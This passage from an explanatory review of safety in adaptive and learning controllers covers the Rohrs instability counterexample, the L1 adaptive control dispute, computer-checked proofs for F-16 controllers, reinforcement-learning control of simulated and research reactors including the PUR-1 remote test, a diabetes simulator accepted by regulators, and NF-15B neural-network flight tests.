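| Command | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, gain drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | Constant 3 | Output seems to settle, gain drifts, then unstable |

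At 16.1 radians per second, about 2.6 cycles a second, the loop delays a sine wave by half a cycle, so a correction adds to the error it was meant to cancel. In the run with the fast command, the loop became unstable even though the gains were still at values that would have been safe if fixed. In the last two runs, the slow drift described in the worked example caused the instability.

The old proofs did not cover this plant because they required the designer to know its relative degree, the number of times one must differentiate the output before the command appears. It is one in the designer's model but three in the full plant. Rohrs and colleagues argued that no designer can know it for a real machine, since every physical system has some fast behaviour the equations leave out.

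They also found that the time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output. In the worked example, likewise, a disturbance of 0.1 instead of 1 makes the drift to instability take 100 times as long, or about 16 hours, so a test lasting an afternoon would end with a good result. Filtering the signals didn't solve the problem in their analysis, and a designer can restrict the commands but not the disturbances.

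The 1983 report concluded that the existing algorithms could not be used with confidence in practice. But the journal version, by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) under the same title, accepted adaptive control where designers could guarantee stability by other means, possibly by switching to a known stable backup controller or adding other "safety nets".

The journal printed a reply by Karl Johan Åström, one of the founders of the field. He welcomed the paper but offered another explanation. The controller was adjusting two gains, but a constant command provides only enough information to determine one. The disturbances could therefore push the gains along a curve of equally good values. A slow, sufficiently large sine wave would have determined both gains. For cases where engineers can't choose the command, Åström suggested monitoring how informative it is, and adding a test signal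 or switching adaptation off when it isn't informative enough. He compared this to the common-sense rule against fitting a model to bad data.

The worked example partly supports Åström. If the command is 2 instead of 0, the same disturbance of 1 moves k only to 6, where it stays, even with the two lags. But Rohrs and colleagues reasonably answered that the sine waves that destabilised their plant counted as sufficient excitation by the usual measure, so the input has to be rich at low frequencies in particular. They also warned that even a well-excited system might tolerate only an extremely small modelling error.

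Landau and colleagues later applied a different adaptive method to the same plant. The method was stable with a first-order model but needed a second-order model to perform well. They concluded that a simple model is enough if it matches the real plant at the frequencies that matter for control. This is reasonable advice, but to follow it the designer must know quite a lot about a plant that is supposed to be uncertain.

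The most definite replies since then have come from capping the gains. Hussain and colleagues found conditions that cover the Rohrs plant for some choice of cap and don't require excitation. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used a similar cap for linear plants with several measurable variables and removed an earlier restriction on where the plant could start. *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) also used projection and simulated a plant with changing coefficients, noise and unmodelled dynamics. The estimates roughly followed the true values, and the noise had little effect on average. An MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, described usable stability margins as a long-standing open problem and offered a solution for linear plants whose variables can all be measured.

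### How fast to adapt: the dispute over L1

Adaptation that is too fast causes instability, a separate problem from slow drift. In the worked example with its lags and disturbance, the system is stable under a constant command of 2, but under a command of 3, small errors around the steady state grow into oscillations. This happens because the effective speed of adaptation is g multiplied by x², so a larger command speeds up adaptation until the gain changes as quickly as the plant itself.

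In a set of slides, Hovakimyan, of the University of Illinois, presents the choice of adaptation speed as the practical problem that adaptive control had reached by the early 2000s. Flight programmes had shown that fast adaptation makes the control signal oscillate and reduces the loop's tolerance of delay. Engineers chose the speed by running many expensive simulations. According to the slides, Boeing's question was "How fast to adapt to be robust?", where robust means able to tolerate the delays and disturbances that the model leaves out. Hovakimyan attributes the 1967 crash of an X-15 rocket plane to an adaptive controller that was stable but not robust.

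Hovakimyan and colleagues proposed L1 adaptive control as the answer. Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, had nuclear plants, space systems and operating rooms in mind as well as transport. For the plant above, it would work like this:

1. The controller rewrites the plant as the ideal model plus an unknown extra term, dx/dt = −2x + u + θx, where θ is really 5.
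2. A predictor runs alongside the plant, using the current estimate of θ.
3. The difference between the predicted and the measured x corrects the estimate, very quickly.
4. The controller works out the command that would cancel the extra term, and passes it through a low-pass filter before it reaches the actuator. The filter lets slow signals through and weakens fast ones.

Fast adaptation then makes the estimate jumpy, but the filter keeps most of the jumpiness from reaching the actuator. The method is named after the L1 norm, which appears in its stability condition. The L1 norm of a linear system is the largest factor by which the system can magnify the peak of a signal. The condition is that the norm of the part that the filter blocks, multiplied by the largest possible θ, must be less than 1. If the designer knows that θ is at most 5 in the worked example, a simple first-order filter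 has to pass frequencies up to at least about 5.7 radians per second.

The central claim for L1 adaptive control is that it "decouples estimation (adaptation) from control (robustness)" (University of Illinois, *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*). Adaptation can be as fast as the computer allows, while the delay that the loop tolerates stays above a fixed positive value. Hovakimyan adds that performance becomes predictable, including in the first seconds after a change. That would be valuable for safety, because the ordinary proof guarantees little about those seconds.

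Critics, including some who had built the older theory, disagreed. In a 2014 note, *L1-Adaptive Control*, Petros Ioannou and colleagues used a simple plant from the L1 literature to compare the method with ordinary model reference adaptive control, which is the same method without the filter. They concluded that the filter worsened both performance and robust stability.

The two sides partly disagree about what to compare. Hovakimyan compares L1 with ordinary adaptive control at high speeds of adaptation, where ordinary adaptive control loses its tolerance of delay. A designer who adapts more slowly doesn't face that problem and may not want the filter. Hovakimyan's own slides also show that the designer still has to trade performance against robustness when choosing the filter. A wider filter brings the plant closer to the ideal model but passes more of the fast signals that unmodelled dynamics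 amplify, and a filter that passes everything gives back ordinary adaptive control. The designer also needs to know the limits of the uncertainty to choose the filter. The claim to have separated adaptation from robustness is therefore right only in the narrow sense that the speed of learning no longer determines how much delay the loop can tolerate.

### Proofs by computer

A proof done by hand usually covers a simplified controller and reaches a general conclusion, such as that the error eventually dies away. Formal verification uses a computer to check a more specific statement about a more specific system, for example that an aircraft starting within 10 degrees of level flight always comes within a given distance of its target in 10 seconds.

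Tiwari (2010), in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, verified a model reference adaptive controller meant for flight in adverse conditions. He wrote the assumptions and guarantees as templates with some numbers left blank. He then used the program QEPCAD to determine whether some choice of numbers makes the guarantee hold for all states that satisfy the assumptions. QEPCAD solves such problems exactly for polynomial formulas, but the computation needed by methods of this kind grows extremely fast with the number of variables, which restricts them to small models.

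Daniel Wagner, Didier Henrion and Martin Hromčík used a different method on models of the F-16 fighter. They describe all possible flights at once by how much time the flights spend in each region of speed, angle and other variables. This turns a hard nonlinear problem into a linear one with infinitely many unknowns. A computer then solves a series of finite approximations, each of which gives a tighter upper limit on the worst final error.

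Wagner, Henrion and Hromčík studied pitching motion in *Measures and LMIs for Adaptive Control Validation* (2020), then rolling and yawing in *Measures and LMIs for Lateral F-16 MRAC Validation* (2020). In both studies a controller passed if the limit on its final error was no more than 0.003 on their scale.

| | Pitch | Roll and yaw |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in the model | 4 | 9 |
| Of these, learned settings | 1 | 1 |
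| Length of flight covered | 10 or 30 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Computing time until the adaptive controller passed | 1 minute to 15 hours | About 20 minutes |
| Longest single calculation | 15 hours | About 3 days |

In one roll case, the control surfaces lost 80% of their effect beyond a bank angle of about 18 degrees. The fixed controller failed from only 2% of the starting points in the simulations, so a coarser sample might have missed the failure. The optimisation method detected it directly, and the adaptive controller passed the method's check. However, the simulations took about 12 seconds, while computing the more precise limits for the nine-variable model took days. In the hardest pitch case, the adaptive controller's limit was 0.00298, so it passed by less than 1%.

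These certificates have a narrow scope. Both studies assumed a single flight speed. The pitch study also cut the learned settings from three to one, replaced an awkward term in the adaptation rule with a smoother one, and left actuator dynamics for later work. The roll study approximated part of the tracking error and left airframe bending for later work. By comparison, the simulated transport aircraft in Matsutani, Crespo and colleagues (2010), *An Adaptive Control Technology for Safety of a GTM-like Aircraft*, has 12 variables, not counting those for the actuators, filters and learned settings.

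The starting point of the learning matters more for safety. Both F-16 studies began with the learned setting at or very near zero, so the certificates apply to a controller that has just been switched on, not to one that has been adapting for an hour. The unstable drift in the worked example took almost ten minutes, so a correct certificate for the first ten seconds would not have revealed the drift.

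### Faster learning and reinforcement learning

Recent theory has tried to get more out of adaptation without excitation. The ordinary rule slows down as x approaches its target, because it multiplies two quantities that are both becoming small. Boveiri and colleagues add a term that shrinks more slowly. For a plant like the one above, the rule would become:

dk/dt = g × (x² + |x|^(2/p))

The designer chooses the number p, which must be 1 or more. A larger p makes the controller keep adapting more strongly close to the target. The paper proves that x still goes to zero and that the total of |x|^(2/p) over all time is finite, which rules out long, slow tails. The result holds for a wide class of nonlinear plants, and the paper's simulations show faster convergence.

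The theorem assumes that nothing disturbs the plant, and the worked example gives reason for caution when something does. With the constant push of 1, the two lags and p = 2, k would rise from 5 to its limit of 28.9 in about 30 seconds under the new rule, instead of 580 seconds under the old one. The new rule does the opposite of a dead zone, because it speeds up adaptation most when the error is small and more likely to come from the disturbance. A cap on k would prevent the runaway, but the proof would then have to cover both the cap and the disturbance.

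Reinforcement learning raises the same problem in a harder form. Richard Sutton and colleagues described it in 1992 as a direct kind of adaptive optimal control. But adaptive control usually adjusts a few numbers in a known equation and is designed primarily for stability, whereas reinforcement learning typically adjusts a large neural network to minimise a total penalty and may have no equation for the plant.

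According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, stability is difficult to prove for learning controllers because the cost function is an average over many possible disturbances, which the learning program has to estimate from samples. The check on stability is therefore incomplete, or the conditions for it may fail. A controller can also do well on this average and still go unstable on rare occasions. Theorists understand the case with a finite number of states well. For continuous plants, Annaswamy and Fradkov found only a few proofs, all with extra assumptions. The strongest they cite use neural networks to approximate the unknown functions, and show that signals stay bounded and that the plant ends up near its target.

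A designer can also combine the methods by training a controller in simulation, freezing it, and adding a small adaptive loop to correct for differences between the simulation and the real plant. The designer can then use existing theory to construct a proof for the adaptive loop, but has to assume that the frozen controller behaves well.

### What the real plant has to satisfy

A proof's conclusion is only as good as its model of the plant. Matsutani, Crespo and colleagues write that when unknown disturbances act on the aircraft, theorists have proved only that its motion ends up within some limits, and only for linear plants. From some starting conditions, the motion might still grow without bound. Researchers have to demonstrate in each case that it stays within acceptable limits, which Matsutani, Crespo and colleagues did by simulation.

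Actuator limits alone can invalidate a global guarantee. If u in the worked example can't go beyond ±6, then once x is above 2, the plant's own growth of 3x exceeds the largest correction the controller can apply, and no value of k will bring x back.

A good proof is still useful, because it replaces a vague worry about learning with conditions that an engineer can check. If the designer caps k at 20, the loop stays stable at that gain only when each of the two lags is below about 65 milliseconds. The lags in the example are 50 milliseconds, so the design has some margin. Someone has to measure the real actuator's lag, and measure it again as the actuator wears, because at 70 milliseconds the aircraft could be unstable even though the algebra would still be correct.

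## Simulation studies, and a test on a working research reactor

Nearly all the evidence on learning controllers for reactors comes from simulation. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error and needs a great many trials. In *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025) trained the simplest of their learned controllers for 2 million simulated seconds, or about 23 days of reactor operation. The controller started from random settings and chose poor actions at first, which no operator would allow on a real core. Training for this long is practical only with a fast simulator, and fast simulators omit some of a real reactor's behavior.

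### What the controller sees and moves

A chain reaction holds steady when each fission leads, on average, to exactly one more. Reactivity, written ρ, measures how far the core is from that balance. Power stays constant when ρ is zero, rises when it is positive and falls when it is negative. Most reactors adjust ρ with rods that absorb neutrons. The Holos-Quad, the 22-megawatt design in the Michigan study, instead uses eight drums around the edge of the core. Each drum has an absorbing layer on one side, and turning that side towards the core lowers ρ.

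The Michigan group simulated the core with point kinetics, which treats the whole core as one point with a single neutron population n:

dn/dt = ((ρ − β)/Λ) × n + λ₁C₁ + … + λ₆C₆

Λ is the time from one generation of neutrons to the next, here 1.68 milliseconds. β is the share of neutrons that are delayed, here 0.48%. Fission fragments emit these neutrons when they decay, seconds or even a minute after fission. The C terms represent six groups of such fragments, and each λ is the decay rate of one group.

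This small share of delayed neutrons makes a reactor controllable. Suppose ρ rises to 0.1% and nothing else changes. If fission released every neutron immediately, power would double about every 1.2 seconds. With the delayed neutrons included, power settles into doubling about every 22 seconds, which is slow enough for a controller that acts once a second. If ρ exceeds β, the delayed neutrons no longer determine how fast power rises.

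Tunkle and colleagues added the effects of temperature and of xenon, which builds up slowly after reactor power is reduced. In their model, warming the fuel and graphite by about 15 °C cancels a reactivity of 0.1%, so the simulated core partly controls itself. That makes it easier to control than the unstable plant in the worked example on proofs. The model doesn't represent position within the core, so it can't show one side running hotter than the other.

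Each second, the learned controller receives the measured power, the power a second earlier, the target power for the next second and the angle of the drums. It then outputs a drum speed of up to half a degree per second in either direction.

### The Michigan comparison

The task was load following, or matching power to a changing demand. All the controllers learned from one 200-second demand curve, which falls from full power to 55% and then climbs to 80%. For each second, the learning program received a reward of 2 minus the error in percentage points. An error above 5 points ended the practice run. The best version of the simplest controller appeared after 1.2 million steps, and more training made it worse. The group kept the best version, but this wouldn't automatically be possible with a controller that learns in service.

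For comparison, the group tuned a PID controller on the same 200 seconds. They then tested the controllers on three new demand curves: a steeper one, one that went down to 30% power, and one that lasted 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours.

| Controller | Steeper run: average error | Low-power run: average error | Long run: average error | Long run: drum movement (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
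| PID, same speed for all drums | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.0064 | 97 |
| One learned agent, same speed for all drums | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 97 |
| One learned agent, eight separate speeds | 0.13 | 0.21 | 2.22 | 2,471 |
| The same, with a penalty for uneven movement | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 352 |
| Eight learned agents, one per drum | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 96 |

On the short runs, the single agent that moved all drums together had less than half the PID controller's error. On the long run, its average error was about 40 times larger than the PID controller's, but its error never exceeded 1 percentage point of full power. The PID controller had the largest momentary error on that run.

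The controllers set the speed of the drums, and each drum's angle is the accumulated result of those speeds. The PID controller therefore keeps turning the drums until even a small lasting error is gone. The learned controller had no such property built in. It turned the drums to counter the xenon, but not quite enough, and an error built up. Tunkle and colleagues concluded that it was not directly minimising the error and that how it worked needed explaining.

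The eight-drum results show how a reward can omit something important. An agent that was free to move each drum separately had the smallest error on both short runs, but it moved the drums unevenly, and on the long run it turned them 25 times as far as the PID controller did. In a real core, uneven drums would heat one side more than the other, but the simulator modeled the core as a single point and did not penalize uneven movement. The solution was to give each drum its own copy of one shared policy (a rule for choosing actions), which kept the movement even. The abstract's claim that this was achieved "without sacrificing performance" is somewhat overstated, because on the short runs the eight agents made at least twice the error of the single agent, and on the steeper of the two they did slightly worse than PID.

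The comparison is also a little unfair to PID. Rotating a drum by one degree has twice as much effect at 90 degrees as at 30, and only the learned controllers received the drum angle as an input. Tunkle and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the gap at low power. An engineer would normally correct for it with gain scheduling on the drum angle, which the study didn't include.

The same caution applies to the tests with noise. The group added random errors to the power reading, with a standard deviation of up to 5 percentage points, and ran each noise level 50 times. The learned controllers kept lower errors than PID and moved the drums less. But the PID controller's largest gain was on the rate of change of the error, which noise inflates. Even with a standard deviation of 1 point, that term alone would typically produce a command of about 0.4 degrees per second, close to the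 drums' limit. Engineers usually filter this term, but the formula in the paper has no filter.

All of these controllers were fixed after training, so the results don't show whether learning in service is safe. The tests varied the demand, the noise and the number of working drums, but used the same physical constants as the training. Tunkle and colleagues acknowledge that point kinetics gives up spatial detail for speed. The University of Michigan says the next steps are calibration and high-fidelity simulation.

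### Simulators in place of plants that do not exist

El-Genk, Schriener and Shaheen at the University of New Mexico describe, in *Remote Control and Autonomous Operation of the Very-Small, Long-Life, Modular (VSLLIM) Microreactor*, a neural network trained to position the control rods of a small sodium-cooled reactor. The group used soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that rewards some variety in the actions it tries. The reactor exists only as a design, so the network controls a simulation, which the group calls a digital twin. The group trained the network before putting it in control, so it too is best counted as frozen. A frozen network is a demanding choice for this reactor because the fuel would change throughout its operating life, which could be 92 years at 1 megawatt or 5.6 years at 10 megawatts (University of New Mexico, 2026).

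The nearest thing to adaptation in service is a simulated supervisor for a 280-megawatt salt-cooled reactor, which Lim, Pylorof and colleagues (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, designed in layers:

1. A reinforcement learning program proposes power targets and pump maintenance, taking into account how worn the pumps are.
2. A reference governor, a program that alters targets before they reach the plant, checks each one against limits on temperature and pump flow.
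3. Three PID controllers carry out the approved target. One moves the control rods, by no more than 5% of full power per minute, and the other two run the pumps to hold the core's inlet at 550 °C and its outlet at 650 °C.
4. A filter compares measurements with a fast approximate model of the plant and corrects the model.

Only the model in the fourth step adapts in service, so the advice given to the upper layers changes as the plant does. Ordinary PID loops move the rods and pumps. Lim and colleagues tested the design on a simulated year of operation, a stream of frequent measurements and a sudden change in conditions.

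No such plant exists, so the measurements came from a detailed simulation program called SAM, which had also produced the data for the fast model. The adaptation therefore had to correct for the difference between a detailed simulation and an approximation of it, which is likely to be easier than correcting for the difference between a model and a real reactor. Lim and colleagues note that SAM itself may fail to capture some physical behaviour.

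Another cautious arrangement keeps a PID controller in charge and adds a learned signal. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID* (2025) reports that the PID controller eventually brought the plant back to a steady state both when the learned signal vanished and when it stuck at one value. The system coped well with the loss of the signal but less well with a stuck one, because a stuck signal keeps acting on the plant.

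*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) points out that studies of learned reactor control tend to report the error along a single run, and seldom how reliably the controller performs across many independent scenarios. The Michigan study repeated its noise tests, but its main comparison uses only three demand curves.

### The test on PUR-1

On 13 July 2026, researchers from Idaho National Laboratory, Purdue University and the University of Illinois announced that they had adjusted a working reactor's power remotely and automatically. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) describes the test as a first for the United States.

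The reactor was PUR-1, in a pool of water under Purdue's campus in Indiana. It dates from 1962 and is the only US reactor licensed for fully digital controls. Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) says its output would run about ten microwave ovens. The Holos-Quad is meant to produce roughly two thousand times as much.

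The control loop connected the reactor, high-performance computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), the team first ran an automatic adjustment system, which it calls a digital control loop, and then added reinforcement learning. Working from Idaho, the researchers smoothed out small power fluctuations and kept the reactor steady without anyone at Purdue moving a control rod by hand. The reactor's own safety controls could override the remote system throughout.

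The control loop had very little influence on the reactor. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Purdue group connected the computers to it. PUR-1's own control system sends out measurements through a data diode, a device that lets information travel only one way, and accepts no commands from outside. The computers send their commands to separate test equipment in the same pool, which has its own controller and a motor that moves one auxiliary rod. The rod is a sealed plastic container of indium foil, a neutron absorber, on an aluminium arm. Moving it changes reactivity slightly, and the reactor's detectors register the effect. The loop had no access to the reactor's three real control rods or its shutdown system.

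This is a sensible way to start, but it limits what the test can show about safety. A bad command could have caused only a small disturbance, which PUR-1's operators and safety system could handle. The reactor's power is also so low that the pool warmed by only about 1 °C in five hours during an earlier experiment that Theos and colleagues used to check their model. A reactor this small also builds up little xenon. The test therefore covered the fast behaviour of neutrons but very little of the slow changes in temperature and xenon that make load following difficult in a larger core.

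The public accounts give few details of the reinforcement learning. Idaho National Laboratory describes a model "running in software that simulates how physical forces interact within the reactor". Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) instead describes the learning model itself as doing the simulating. Neither account mentions where the model ran or how it compared with the simpler loop. They also don't mention whether it kept learning during the test, so it can't be classed as frozen or adaptive. Theos and colleagues list reinforcement learning as one way to drive the auxiliary rod, but the control results they present are for PID and model predictive control. The test is good evidence that a remote loop can hold a very small reactor steady, but not yet that learning improved the control.

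Neither account gives the delay around the three-site loop. The Purdue paper gives a figure of 390 milliseconds, but this comes from separate tests of encrypted transmission from the reactor to the twin, with up to 2,000 signals, and excludes the time the models take to run. PUR-1's control system works in one-second cycles, so encryption on that scale would leave 610 milliseconds for everything else. The models that estimate power and reactivity fitted into that time, but the three-dimensional display of neutrons sometimes didn't. Routing data through a cloud service also adds delay, and POWER Magazine quotes the Idaho laboratory as calling an earlier reactor twin "near real-time" for this reason. If data go missing, a filter in the Purdue twin estimates the reactor's state from its equations until measurements return.

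A related design at Purdue leaves more decisions to software. Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, describes a program that first identifies what the reactor is doing, such as starting up or holding power. Fixed rules then narrow the list of possible actions, a neural network forecasts the result of each, and a scoring system picks the best. The program rejects any action forecast to break a safety limit. That protection depends on accurate forecasts near the limits, where data is scarcest. Chatzidakis makes a similar point about detecting cyberattacks, where a shortage of abnormal data can limit what the software learns.

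### A simulator that regulators accepted

Medicine has a simulator with a much stronger record. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, accepted a computer model of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal trials in the early testing of automated insulin delivery. A developer could then try a dosing program on virtual patients and, if it did well, apply to test it on people.

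Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built the model from a study of 204 people without diabetes. The volunteers ate a meal, and the researchers used chemical tracers to distinguish glucose from the food, glucose made by the liver and glucose taken up by the tissues. They then altered the model to represent people who make no insulin and created 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

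The simulator gained acceptance because its developers compared its virtual patients with real ones, using data from outside the original study. The fall in glucose per unit of insulin, which distinguished the two people in the invented dosing example, varied across the virtual patients much as it does across real ones. The model also reproduced glucose records from trials in children and from experiments in which doctors deliberately brought on mildly low glucose in adults. The developers later revised how the model handles low glucose and checked the new version against a clinical trial with 24 patients.

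The range of virtual patients matters as much as the accuracy of each one. A dosing program that works for the average patient can still fail for the most sensitive child in the set, and researchers can find that failure in simulation without harming anyone. Animal trials could never have covered that range, since a few dogs or pigs don't represent the variety of human patients.

But the FDA accepted the simulator only as a replacement for animal trials, and trials in patients still had to follow. The 2008 version left out exercise and illness, and it kept a virtual patient's sensitivity to insulin the same all day. This made it an easy test for an adaptive pump, which was trying to learn that sensitivity. The developers added daily variation about ten years later. A simulator also includes only the meals that testers write into it, so the unrecorded snack that misled the controller in the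 earlier example would appear only if a tester had thought of it.

Reactor designers can't simply copy this method from diabetes researchers, who had thousands of patients to measure. The designer of a new reactor may have no reactor of that type to measure until the first one runs.

### Errors that the simulator and the controller share

PUR-1 let Theos and colleagues compare their models with a real core. They placed more than 60 gold foils at the edge of the core, where neutrons made the gold radioactive, and used the radiation from each foil to work out the number of neutrons there. A detailed simulation, which at first took about two hours per run, differed from the foil measurements by 6.75% on average. The group then trained a neural network on about 2,500 runs of that simulation to get answers fast enough for live use. The network differed from the simulation by 3.62% on average,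 but from the foil measurements by 17.81%.

Part of that gap arises because the first figure covers the whole core, while the second covers only its edge, where the foils were and where the network is less accurate. Even so, checking the network only against the simulation used to train it would have made it seem far more accurate than the foils showed. The same problem arises if designers test a learned controller in the simulator used to train it, because any error in the simulator affects both the training and the test. The problem gets worse when one model is trained on another. Tunkle and colleagues mention an earlier study of drum positions in which the simulator was itself a neural network, trained on thousands of results from a detailed simulator.

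Over two full cycles of raising and lowering power, the PUR-1 twin's power predictions differed from the measurements by 9.2% on average. Theos and colleagues attributed this mainly to errors passed from model to model and to possible mistakes in the curves that give each control rod's effect on reactivity. A controller uses these curves to calculate how far to move a rod. Feedback would correct much of the resulting error, because the controller keeps measuring the real power, so a 9% error in prediction doesn't mean a 9% error in control. But the Michigan controllers differed by a few tenths of a percentage point on the short runs, so an error in the rod or drum curves could change their ranking.

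Simulation is still the best way to compare two controllers under identical conditions, and the only practical way to test them under thousands of rare conditions. If a controller fails in none of 3,000 independent random runs, its failure rate in runs of that kind is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Collecting the same evidence on a real reactor would take years and would mean causing faults on purpose. However, the figure holds only for the simulator's physics and the mix of faults that the tester chose. Designers can allow for some errors by varying the simulator's constants from run to run, which tests the controller against a range of drum curves or temperature effects, but this doesn't account for effects that they left out of the simulator.

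At PUR-1, for example, an ultrasonic sensor measured the auxiliary rod's position, but it also picked up reflections from nearby objects, so the reading sometimes jumped when the rod had not moved. The Purdue group had to filter the signal and move the sensor. A controller trained on clean position data would not have encountered those jumps in training, and one that kept learning in service might have treated them as a change in the reactor.

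## Tests in flight and in orbit

A flight test exposes a controller to things a simulator may leave out, such as sensor noise, delays between computers, a structure that bends and the habits of pilots. Engineers can also take fewer risks in flight, because the aircraft has to land safely. Adaptive autopilots flew on the X-15 rocket plane in the 1960s, and research on them revived in the 1990s with neural networks. The most informative results come from an F-15 on which adaptation sometimes made the handling worse.

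### Early flights with neural networks

In December 1998, Boeing flew adaptive software called RESTORE on the X-36, a remotely piloted research aircraft that, according to NASA, was 28% of the size of the tailless fighter it represented. An aircraft with no tail depends more heavily on its remaining control surfaces. RESTORE used a neural network to compensate for damaged or malfunctioning flaps, ailerons and rudders. The X-36 flew with it twice, which NASA says proved the approach viable. Two flights can show that the software runs and keeps the aircraft flying, but they are far too few to estimate how often it would fail.

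NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme began more cautiously, on a modified F-15 with a neural network trained beforehand on the aircraft's aerodynamic data. FlightGlobal reported 15 flights in four weeks, at speeds from Mach 0.6 to 1.2. NASA said the system worked extremely well but overshot a little in pitch, and some pilots found it "a bit sloppy".

The next version learned in flight and flew only below the speed of sound. The designers had planned to include supersonic flight but dropped it because of design difficulties and limited resources, according to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues.

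### How the F-15 controller learned

The controller that flew in 2006 was a form of model reference adaptive control. A reference model converted the pilot's stick movements into the response an ideal aircraft would give. A fixed controller then calculated the control surface positions needed to produce that response, using simplified equations for the F-15, and PID feedback corrected much of the remaining error. The neural network added a further correction for pitch, roll and yaw.

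"Neural network" is a grand name for what flew. To keep the number of weights down, the designers had removed the terms that multiply one input by another, which left a weighted sum:

correction = w₁ × input₁ + w₂ × input₂ + …

There were seven weights for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw. The inputs included the commands for all three directions, the errors and a constant. Eighty times a second, the software adjusted each weight by a rule of this form:

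dw/dt = −G × (error × input + L × |error| × w)

G sets the speed of learning. The term with L is leakage, scaled by the size of the error. The designers also capped the weights and gave the learning a dead zone, so the F-15 used all three standard remedies for parameter drift. They set the dead zone's threshold 20% above the errors they saw when flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres with a healthy aircraft in the simulator.

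The network ran on a single research computer, while the aircraft's main flight controls had four redundant channels. NASA therefore had to assume that any command from the network might be wrong. A program called the floating limiter let the network's correction move freely within a small window. The window could drift slowly to allow the large, steady correction that an aircraft with a jammed surface needs to fly level. If the correction changed too quickly, the limiter slowed it down. If it kept reaching the edge of the window or crossed an outer limit, the flight computers disconnected the experimental system. The limiter caused no needless disconnections in normal flying, but it triggered a few disconnections when the pilots flew aggressively.

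Another safeguard depended on people on the ground. After a failure, the controller may combine the control surfaces in ways the aircraft's designers never intended, which can overload the structure. With the left half of the tail stuck four degrees from its normal position, for example, the right half moved three degrees further and each aileron moved more than five degrees to keep the aircraft level. NASA wanted to run a model of the structural loads on board, but it needed too much memory for the flight computer. Engineers instead watched the loads from a control room, which an aircraft damaged in combat would not have, and planned only manoeuvres that the model predicted would stay within 70% of the design limit. Loads on the ailerons still reached 84% of the limit a few times.

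### When adaptation made the handling worse

NASA used the flight control software to simulate two kinds of failure. The first froze the left stabilator, half of the horizontal tail, at or near its normal (trim) position. Because the two stabilators provide most of the control in both pitch and roll, a pitch command then produced about half the expected pitching force and also rolled the aircraft. The second made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small wings near the nose, responded to the angle of the airflow.

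Two test pilots flew in formation with an F-18 and tracked it through a turn, with adaptation on and off. They scored each task on the Cooper-Harper scale of handling qualities, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). A score of 1 to 3 means the handling is satisfactory, and 7 or more means it has major deficiencies. They used a separate scale for pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and add to the oscillation instead of stopping it. On that scale, 1 means no tendency to oscillate, and 5 means the oscillations tend to grow when the pilot tries to control the aircraft tightly.

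Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give these scores for holding a precise position in formation with the stabilator frozen:

| Frozen position | Pilot | Handling, adaptation off | Handling, adaptation on | Oscillation, adaptation off | Oscillation, adaptation on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4, later 3 | 4, falling to 3 |
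| At trim | B | 4 | Pitch 4, roll 7 | 4 | Pitch 2, roll 4 |
| 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2° from trim | B | 3 | Pitch 4, roll 7 | 2 | Pitch 2, roll 5 |
| 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4° from trim | B | 3 | Pitch 4, roll 4 | 2 | Pitch 2, roll 2 |

Pilot A either liked the adaptive controller or saw little difference. Pilot B twice rated it 7 in roll after setting off sideways oscillations. Results on the turning task were also mixed. With the stabilator frozen 2° from trim, pilot B rated fine tracking in pitch 2.5 without adaptation and 6 with it.

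Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the roll problem to individual weights. One weight in the pitch network fed the roll command into pitch. This reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled the aircraft but distorted the roll response. A larger weight in the roll network would have corrected the distortion with no apparent drawback. That weight could have gone as far as −0.5 but stayed at −0.15, because the roll errors remained inside the dead zone, where the weights do not adapt, even while the aircraft was oscillating. A smaller dead zone would help in this case but would make the controller more sensitive to small errors.

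The pilots also adapted to the simulated failures. When pilot A first flew with the stabilator frozen at trim and adaptation off, he scored the handling at 6 for reaching the position and 5 for holding it. A fault in a control channel ended that flight before he could try the same failure with adaptation on. On a later flight, again with adaptation off, his scores for both tasks improved to 3. He had got used to the failure and was unconsciously moving the stick diagonally to cancel the roll. A simple before-and-after comparison would have counted part of that improvement as an effect of the network. The diagonal movements may also have affected what the network learned, because they made pitch and roll change together, so their effects were harder to separate. Bomben and colleagues suggested using guest pilots who had not practised on the milder failures.

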